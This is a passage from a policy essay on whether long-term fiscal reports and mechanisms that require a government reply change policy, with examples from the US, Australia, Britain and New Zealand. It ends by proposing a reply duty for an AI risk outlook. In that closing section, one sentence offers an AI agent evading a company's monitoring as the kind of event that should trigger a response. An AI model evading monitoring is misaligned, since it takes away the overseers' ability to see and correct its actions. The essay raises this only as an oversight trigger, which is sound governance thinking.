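The projections have influenced the political agenda. In 2010 President Obama set up a bipartisan commission on the debt, led by Erskine Bowles and Alan Simpson. Eleven of its 18 members backed a plan of tax rises and spending cuts, three short of the 14 needed to send it to Congress. Politicians of both parties still cite the plan, but Congress has never passed it.

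The 2025 law shows that the warnings have little influence when voters expect to keep a tax cut. Brookings' *An update on the federal budget outlook* compares the CBO's projections from before and after the law. Policy changes account for much of the 16-point rise in projected debt for 2055. The law added more to deficits than the new tariffs were expected to take away. It also helped raise projected interest rates, which adds further to the debt. If Congress makes the law's temporary tax cuts permanent and keeps government services at their current level, debt reaches 211% by 2056.

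The same comparison shows why a long horizon is useful. The projected debt ratio for 2035 fell slightly between the two editions because the CBO now expects a larger economy. A member of Congress who read only the ten-year figures could conclude that the outlook had improved a little, although the projection for 2055 had become much worse.

The strongest American example of action on a long-term warning is Congress's 1983 decision to raise the full Social Security pension age from 65 to 67, which predates the CBO's outlook. Congress phased in the change so slowly that it applies in full only to people born in 1960 or later. Social Security's trustees publish 75-year projections by law, and these shaped the reform, but Congress acted when it did because the main trust fund was months from being unable to pay full benefits on time. The fund is heading for the same point again, and Congress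 has so far done nothing comparable.

### Australia: 67 but not 70

Australia's Treasury has published Intergenerational Reports, which look 40 years ahead, since 2002. In 2013, New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General reported that the Australian Treasury claimed some success in influencing policy debate with its 2010 edition. Australia has changed its pension age, so such influence is easier to test there than in New Zealand.

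In its May 2009 Budget, Australia's Labor government announced that the pension age would rise from 65 to 67, by six months every two years from 2017 to 2023. The 2010 Intergenerational Report can't have caused this, because it came out eight months later. The 2002 and 2007 editions had set out the cost of ageing and may well have prepared politicians for the idea. But the government was also holding large reviews of pensions and the tax system, and the tax review panel, led by the Treasury's top official, recommended 67. The Budget also raised the pension for single people, and everyone affected by the higher pension age had at least eight years' notice. The opposition did not block the change.

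In 2014 a Liberal-National government proposed raising the pension age further, to 70 by 2035. The Treasury published another Intergenerational Report in March 2015, while the proposal was stuck in the Senate. The report compared three scenarios, including one in which Parliament passed the government's plans, and critics accused ministers of using it to sell their Budget. The Senate never passed the increase, and Scott Morrison dropped it in September 2018, days after becoming prime minister.

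Both attempts had similar long-term evidence behind them. The government that succeeded offered something in return and faced no determined opposition. The other made its proposal in a very unpopular Budget, alongside cuts that many voters thought it had promised not to make, and lacked a Senate majority. The reports gave both governments an argument but, as far as anyone can tell, did not decide either outcome.

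The first edition has a better claim to have changed policy. The government released it with the 2002 Budget, which also proposed that patients pay more towards subsidised medicines, one of the fastest-growing costs in the projections. The Senate refused the increase at first and agreed to it in 2004. But the plan to raise charges could have prompted the report, since ministers who wanted the increase had a good reason to publish projections that made it look necessary.

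The pension age is now 67 in Australia and 65 in New Zealand. Both countries' Treasuries have warned about population ageing for two decades, so the warnings don't explain the difference.

### What the statistical studies measure

Economists comparing many countries have found moderately encouraging evidence that independent fiscal institutions improve budgets. Their studies provide little evidence about long-term reports, however, because researchers have mostly examined the institutions' work monitoring fiscal rules and preparing forecasts. According to Chote, 44 of the 55 or so institutions monitor fiscal rules and 18 prepare forecasts.

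Jeffrey Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries. Governments overestimated their budget balance by an average of 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Chile, where panels of outside experts estimate the economy's trend and the long-run price of copper, avoided the bias. These averages show how much bias an independent forecaster would have to correct, but Chile alone is weak evidence that independence would correct it.

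Frankel and Jesse Schreger (2013) followed this up for the eurozone in *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone*. Governments were especially optimistic when their deficits already exceeded the EU's limit of 3% of GDP, wrongly forecasting a rapid improvement. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent institution provides budget forecasts. Roel Beetsma, Xavier Debrun and colleagues (2019) found much the same in European data in *Independent Fiscal Councils*. Countries with a council had more accurate and less optimistic forecasts, and kept to their fiscal rules more often.

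Whether the councils reduce deficits is less clear. Debrun and Tidiane Kinda (2014), in *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility*, found that having a council was not enough by itself. Stronger budget balances were associated with real independence from politicians, a role in producing or assessing forecasts, monitoring of fiscal rules, and a strong presence in public debate. Carolin Nerlich and Wolf Heinrich Reuter (2013), in *The Design of National Fiscal Frameworks and Their Budgetary Impact*, studied the 27 countries then in the EU between 1990 and 2012. They found that numerical rules were associated with better budget balances, especially where an independent council supported the rule. This is the research behind King's remark to the Lords that councils work better alongside rules.

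All of these studies face the problem that careful governments may be more likely to set up fiscal councils, and statistical controls can only partly remove it. Features like a strong presence in public debate are even harder to interpret, because a council may be prominent in countries where voters already care about deficits. EU law helps researchers somewhat because it required eurozone members to set up independent monitoring bodies whether or not they wanted them. But the requirement came soon after the debt crisis, when lenders were forcing many of the same governments to cut their deficits.

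The studies also measure effects that appear within a few years. A forecast for 2013 can be checked against the results for 2013, and a broken rule is visible when the accounts are published. A 40-year projection can't be checked so soon. A council could greatly improve next year's forecast, and the estimates above would be the same whether or not it also influenced the pension age. The same caution applies to the saving in borrowing costs that the Resolution Foundation calculated for the OBR, since lenders could be responding to its five-year forecasts rather than its long-term report.

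### What happens when voters learn about the debt

After New Zealand's 2025 statement, Miles Workman, an economist at the bank ANZ, told RNZ that politicians would be unable to make the necessary changes until they had public support. If he is right, the reports could work by changing voters' minds first. Experiments can test this better than comparisons between countries because researchers choose at random who gets the information.

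Christopher Roth, Sonja Settele and Johannes Wohlfart (2022) report a series of such experiments in *Beliefs About Public Debt and the Demand for Government Spending*. They surveyed more than 4,000 Americans and told half of them the size of the federal debt as a share of GDP, which most people had underestimated. Those who learned the true figure became less supportive of government spending, and remained so in a follow-up four weeks later. Their views on taxation, the other way to reduce a deficit, hardly changed.

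In *Does Information Increase Political Support for Pension Reform?* (2012), Tito Boeri and Guido Tabellini studied a subject closer to that of the long-term reports. They gave a random half of a sample of Italians detailed, neutral material on how the pension system works and what it costs. People who absorbed the information became more willing to accept reform. But many people don't read what they receive, and those who do may be easier to persuade.

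The experiments leave a good deal out. The Americans learned today's debt, not a projection for 2065, which they might find easier to dismiss. Nobody in either study heard an opposition party call the figures scaremongering, as voters do in a campaign. People who say in a survey that spending should fall may still punish the government that cuts their own pension, as the backlash over the winter fuel payment suggests.

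The largest difference between an experiment and a published report is probably reach. Researchers show the figures to everyone in the treated group, but a finance ministry can't show them to every voter. Suppose, hypothetically, that reading a long-term statement made a person ten percentage points more likely to accept a higher pension age, and that 3% of voters read it. Support among all voters would rise by 0.3 points, too little for any party to notice. Press coverage reaches many more people than the document does, but it usually gives one alarming figure and none of the reasoning.

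New Zealand's Treasury could measure the effect itself. It must publish its next statement by 2029, when the next regular election is due. It could send a short summary to a random sample of voters and nothing to a similar group. It could then ask both groups what they think about the pension age, straight away and again just before the election. An office that published an AI risk outlook could do the same with its first edition.

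## What makes governments answer a report, and keep the law that requires it?

Once New Zealand's finance minister has presented the Treasury's long-term statement to the House, the law requires nothing more of anyone. The table lists the main arrangements that require more, from weakest to strongest.

| Device | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tabling | Someone puts the report before parliament | New Zealand's long-term statement |
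| Committee hearing | MPs examine the report and question its authors | The same statement, under the rules of the House |
| Duty to respond | The government publishes a reply by a deadline | The British Treasury's replies to the OBR |
| Soft trigger | A given reading obliges someone to make a proposal or hold a debate | The US Medicare funding warning |
| Hard trigger | A given reading changes taxes, spending or benefits automatically | Sweden's pension formula |

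The OECD's 2009 study of 12 countries uses the terms "soft trigger" and "hard trigger." It recommended publishing projections annually, tying them directly to the yearly budget, and linking their results to fiscal targets, spending ceilings or benefit formulas. It argued that a projection cannot improve a country's finances unless officials communicate it well and connect it to decisions.

In 2009, only Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States presented their projections with the budget. Canada, Germany and Sweden had automatic rules, but these covered pension schemes, and the study found no case in which a projection of the whole public finances had set off a trigger of either kind. The study also said it was "almost certainly premature" to judge what the projections had achieved, because most countries had only recently begun to publish them. Its advice was sensible but untested,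 since the evidence of success was anecdotal, such as Norwegian politicians using the projections as a common starting point for debate.

Committee hearings are easy to arrange, but they don't guarantee a government reply. In New Zealand, a standing order sends the long-term statement to the Finance and Expenditure Committee, according to New Zealand Parliament's *Public Finance Amendment Bill* (2025). If the committee makes a recommendation to the government, ministers must reply within 60 working days. But the committee doesn't have to make one, and the government usually has enough MPs on the committee to prevent it.

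### What the British Treasury chose to answer

The British Treasury is "legally committed" to answer the OBR's reports on fiscal risks, according to the OBR's *Government's response to the 2017 Fiscal risks report*, and the Charter gives it a year to do so. It took about a year to answer the 2017 report. HM Treasury's *Government Response to the 2023 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report* (2023) took four months, but the UK government's *Government Response to the 2024 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report* (2025) took nine, appearing about a month before the OBR's next report.

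The UK government replied to the July 2025 report on Budget day, 26 November, with its *Government Response to the 2025 Fiscal Risks and Sustainability Report* (2025). The timing fits the OECD's advice to link reports to budgets, but few journalists have time for a second document on Budget day. The table sorts the response's main contents into new announcements and references to existing policy.

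| Risk | What the government offered | New? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of fuel duty as drivers switch to electric cars | A per-mile charge on electric cars | Yes |
| Poor management of the state's assets and debts | A framework for managing them, and guidance on private debts the state might have to cover in a crisis, with a £15 million fund | Yes |
| Too little room against the fiscal rules | More than double the previous margin | Yes |
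| Pension funds buying fewer government bonds | A consultation on selling more short-term debt | Yes, but only a consultation |
| Welfare spending | £2 billion in 2030-31 from better administration and less fraud, plus two reviews | Partly |
| Pension costs | A Pensions Commission and a review of the pension age, both launched in July | No |
| Climate change | The carbon plan published in October | No |
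| Defence | Spending of 2.6% of GDP from 2027 | No |
| Health | The ten-year plan published in July | No |

Most of the new action was administrative. Few voters object to guidance on managing assets, though the charge on electric cars and the higher taxes that helped widen the margin did hurt the government politically. On pensions, the government offered reviews, including one of the pension age that a 2014 law already required. Its reply never mentions the triple lock, although the OBR's report had warned about the cost. The Charter requires a response but lets ministers choose which warnings to discuss.

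The reply is also weak evidence that the OBR caused any of the new measures. The government had since 2024 been changing how it manages assets, and officials could have listed under each risk whatever ministers were already doing. Still, a reply on the record lets an MP ask why a subject is missing from it.

By early December, the Treasury did not seem to have published a separate reply to the OBR's July 2026 report, although it had published a Budget on 28 October. It has until July 2027 to reply.

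### The Medicare warning

The United States has tried a stronger approach. A 2003 law requires the trustees of Medicare, the health programme, to estimate the share of its spending that will come from general taxation instead of dedicated sources such as payroll taxes and premiums. They must report if they expect that share to pass 45% in the current year or any of the next six, and if they do so two years in a row, they issue a "Medicare funding warning". The president must then send Congress a bill in response within 15 days of the next budget, and special rules let that bill skip some of the usual obstacles.

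The trustees issued the first warning in 2007. In February 2008 President George W. Bush sent a bill that would have charged richer pensioners more for drug coverage and limited damages in malpractice cases. The Democratic-controlled House voted in July to switch off the special rules, and did so again for the following Congress in January 2009. The Senate never passed the bill. The trustees repeated the warning every year until 2013 and began issuing it again in 2018, but no later president seems to have sent a bill in response. The Obama administration described the requirement as advisory, because the Constitution lets presidents decide which laws to recommend.

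One chamber could easily disable the trigger by changing its own rules. The trigger also measured the wrong thing, the share of Medicare's funding that came from general taxation. Congress had designed the parts of Medicare that pay for doctors and drugs to run largely on general taxation, so the share rises as those parts grow. A government could end the warning by raising payroll taxes, without reducing the programme's cost. Politicians who disliked the trigger therefore had a respectable reason to ignore it.

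In 2010 Congress created a harder trigger for the same programme. If Medicare's spending per person grew faster than a set rate, an Independent Payment Advisory Board would propose cuts that would take effect unless Congress passed equivalent savings. Opponents in both parties objected to unelected officials making such decisions. Spending growth never exceeded that rate, no president appointed a single member, and Congress abolished the board in February 2018. The earlier, softer trigger is still law, probably because ignoring it has no consequences.

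### Pension rules that act by themselves

Hard triggers have worked better in pensions. Sweden's scheme compares its assets with what it owes, and when the ratio falls below one, pensions grow more slowly than wages until it recovers. The rule cut pensions in 2010, 2011 and 2014. Politicians softened the cuts by averaging the value of the scheme's reserve fund over three years and by lowering pensioners' taxes, but they kept the rule. Five parties had agreed on the reform in the 1990s, so no large party could blame a rival for it.

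Germany's government set a minimum pension level in 2018 and extended it to 2031 in a law passed in December 2025, so the formula that slows pension growth has little effect. Canada's rule applies only if actuaries find the main pension plan unsustainable and the federal and provincial governments can't agree on a remedy. Contributions would then rise to cover half of the shortfall, within a yearly limit, and pensions would be frozen for three years. Canada has never had to use the rule.

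Canada's design is the most useful to copy because it leaves politicians free to choose a better answer but penalizes them for giving none. However, all three rules depend on an actuary's calculation that leads directly to a small change in pensions or contributions, and AI risk has no comparable calculation.

### The Climate Change Committee

Britain's Climate Change Committee has more legal support than the OBR. The Climate Change Act 2008 created the committee, which recommends legally binding five-year limits on emissions, known as carbon budgets. It reports to Parliament on progress every summer, and the government must reply by mid-October. Ministers must publish their reasons if they set a different limit from the one it recommended. The committee can also tell ministers which policies are missing, which the OBR is not allowed to do.

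For *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (2021), Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan analysed how members of both Houses cited the committee in debates and interviewed people involved in climate policy. They found that politicians of different parties treated the committee as a trusted source of information and used its work to question ministers. This is good evidence that the committee influenced debate, but it can't show how much the committee reduced emissions. Ministers accepted its advice on the level of each of the first six carbon budgets. Britain met the first three, though a recession and the decline of coal made that easier.

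The committee also reports on how well the country is preparing for floods, heat and other effects of a warmer climate, and the government has to answer those reports too. The committee has complained for years that preparation is too slow. The government published replies to both of the committee's 2025 reports, but on preparation it promised only to explore how to set stronger objectives. The committee and the duty to reply are the same for both subjects, but only emissions have a numerical limit in law. Emissions may also have been easier to cut, because wind and solar power became much cheaper over the same years.

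A legal limit also lets outsiders go to court. The High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets were unlawful, and ministers had to rewrite them. Nobody could bring a similar case over the reply to the OBR's warning about pensions, because no law limits pension spending.

The strength of the Climate Change Act has provoked opposition. Almost no MPs voted against it in 2008, but that broad support did not last. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it, although her party had been in government for 14 of the previous 16 years and had tightened the Act's emissions target in 2019.

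### The reports New Zealand dropped

New Zealand cut two reporting duties in 2026, both dating from 2020. One required the Treasury to report on the country's wellbeing every four years. The Treasury published its first report in 2022, and the *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026* repealed the duty from 1 July, before the second was due. The Act did not change the requirement for a long-term fiscal statement.

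The New Zealand Treasury's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) gave the department's reasons. The Treasury had to produce four regular long-term reports, more than any other department, and the work took analysts away from new problems. The wellbeing report overlapped with other departments' research, for example on young people's education. The fiscal statement had no such overlap and was part of the Treasury's core job. Willis, the finance minister, argued that the Treasury should give economic and fiscal advice, not "hazy feel-good ideas", according to the New Zealand National Party's *Fiscal responsibility and disclosure beefed up* (2026).

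Labour called the change a "retrograde step" in the committee's report on the bill. It argued that GDP and other fiscal measures reveal little about health or social cohesion, and that dropping the wellbeing duties would make it harder for Parliament to hold governments to account. The Treasury conceded that the public would lose a regular analysis written independently of ministers. It had consulted only other parts of the public service, the Auditor-General's office and Parliament's Office of the Clerk, and its own quality panel found this consultation inadequate.

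The second change was to the long-term insights briefings. Since 2020 each department head had had to publish a briefing on future risks and opportunities at least every three years, independently of ministers and after two rounds of public consultation. There were 34 of these briefings. New Zealand Parliament's *Public Service Amendment Act 2026* (2026) replaced them in June with a single briefing by the head of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, who must still write it independently and consult on a draft.

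Judith Collins, the minister responsible, had argued that the first briefings overlapped, that the law specified too much, and that departments should think about the long term all the time instead of once every three years. Her paper appears in the Public Service Commission's *Amendments to Public Service Act 2020* (2025). The prime minister's department had also found that consulting twice added time and cost.

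Labour, in the Governance and Administration Committee's *Public Service Amendment Bill* (2025), doubted that departments would keep writing briefings once the law stopped requiring them. David Wilson, the Clerk of the House, said almost every committee of MPs had received a briefing on its own subject and would now lose that chance to question departments, though he accepted that the briefings needed better coordination (RNZ (2025)). The Taxpayers' Union's *Supplementary Submission on Long-Term Insights Briefings (LTIBs)* proposed, as a compromise, that departments write joint briefings by sector. The Taxpayers' Union campaigns for lower government spending, so its objection is hard to dismiss as a defence of bureaucracy. Of the 94 submissions on the whole bill, 68 opposed it and five supported it, but most of the committee was satisfied with the plan.

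The government never tested its case carefully. According to the Public Service Commission's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025), officials treated the briefings as an internal matter and exempted the change from impact analysis. The law was only four years old, and nobody had comprehensively reviewed it.

### Why the fiscal statement survived

The fiscal statement has had more time to win support than the two duties that ended in 2026. Parliament required it in 2004 under a Labour-led government, and National-led governments have kept it since, adding a report on the state's investments in 2013. The two duties came from a Labour-led government and ended six years later under a National-led one. Many commenters on wellbeing reporting in 2018 warned that it would last only if both main parties supported it.

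The Treasury explains that detailed rules are more likely to be repealed because each new government wants to set priorities its own way. That fits the wellbeing rules, but the same Act added detailed rules on fiscal risks. The Treasury wanted those because flexible rules had let the quality of disclosure decline over 25 years. Whether a rule survives seems to depend less on how detailed it is than on whether the next government shares its purpose. Willis complained that the previous government's accounts had not made clear that some funding for medicines was temporary, so she had a personal reason to want stricter disclosure. More generally, a party benefits from strict disclosure rules when it expects to inherit another party's accounts.

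Governments can easily satisfy vague duties without changing anything. The wellbeing law also made ministers state wellbeing objectives before each Budget. In 2024 the government met this requirement by declaring that its general policy goals were also its wellbeing objectives.

The fiscal statement may also have survived because it requires little of ministers, who can use its figures in a speech and ignore the rest. That can't be the whole explanation, because ministers didn't have to reply to the wellbeing report either. Three laws are too few to separate the effects of age, cost, party and purpose. But 34 briefings were plainly harder to defend than one statement, since any department that found the work a nuisance could support the change.

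Promises that aren't written into law last even less well. Australian law requires an Intergenerational Report at least every five years. The OECD noted that in December 2008 the government agreed to publish one every three years, but the next edition after 2010 came five years later, under a different government.

### Who would have to answer an AI outlook

The simplest thing to copy would be Britain's duty to respond, with two changes. The deadline should be three months rather than nine, because after nine months companies would probably have replaced many of the models an outlook described. Ministers should also have to answer every numbered finding by announcing a new measure and its date, naming an existing policy, or giving a reason for doing nothing. Under that rule, the British Treasury could still have kept the triple lock, but it would have had to defend the decision.

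Different findings need answers from different people:

| Finding | Who answers | What they must publish |
|---|---|---|
| A government department is unprepared | That department's minister | A plan, or reasons for having none |
| A company lacks a safeguard that specialists think necessary | The company, then the minister for AI | The date for adding it, or reasons for refusing |
| An indicator passes a level that ministers set in advance | The minister for AI, with the Cabinet committee on AI | A proposal, followed by a vote in the Commons |
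| A system the government uses has a serious flaw | The head of the public service | A decision to restrict the system or not |

New Zealand already has much of what the last row requires. The same Act that cut the briefings allows the Public Service Commissioner to restrict or ban a product or supplier across government agencies when national security or the national interest is at risk. The Commissioner must take advice from the intelligence agencies, keep the restriction in proportion to the risk and, where practicable, notify a supplier that has a presence in the country. An AI law could require the Commissioner to decide whether to use this power within, say, two weeks of a serious finding. This would be a soft trigger, because the Commissioner would have to make a decision but could decline to impose a restriction.

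The third row is closest to the Medicare warning and could fail in the same way. A level based on a test that soon becomes too easy for models would trigger a warning every year, and ministers would learn to ignore it. A better trigger would be an event, such as an AI agent evading a company's monitoring during real work. In Britain, no law can stop Parliament from voting to set the trigger aside, but it would have to do so in public.

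The Canadian approach could give the trigger some force. If the minister published no proposal by the deadline, departments could not sign new contracts for the system concerned until one appeared. This would mainly affect the government's own plans and the supplier, which would have a strong reason to press the minister for an answer. People outside government could still use the system, so a mistake would do limited damage.

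A trigger that forces a stronger response should require more proof. Suppose a laboratory detects a real danger 80% of the time and wrongly reports one 10% of the time when there is none (invented numbers). If the law required two laboratories to agree, and their errors were independent, false alarms would fall to 1%, but the pair would detect only 64% of real dangers. One laboratory's result should therefore be enough to make a minister write a proposal, which does little harm if the alarm is false, but an automatic ban should require both.

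Hard triggers on the companies themselves would be much riskier. If a rule halted all use of a model once a test reached a given result, the developer would have a strong reason to dispute the test, and the people writing the outlook would have a reason not to report the result. A government that wants this power could give it to a regulator, with a right of appeal, and use the outlook as evidence.

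The law would also have to survive a change of government. It would probably last longer if the main opposition party helped to write it and if it required one report, with a chapter for each parliamentary subject committee, such as health or defence. New Zealand's committee on the public service bill recommended that its successor review the new arrangement after the next briefing. An AI law could require a similar review after the third edition, to publish how many findings ministers had answered, how many promises they had kept and how much staff time the work had taken. A future government could still repeal the duty, but MPs would have that evidence, which was missing when New Zealand's government cut the briefings.
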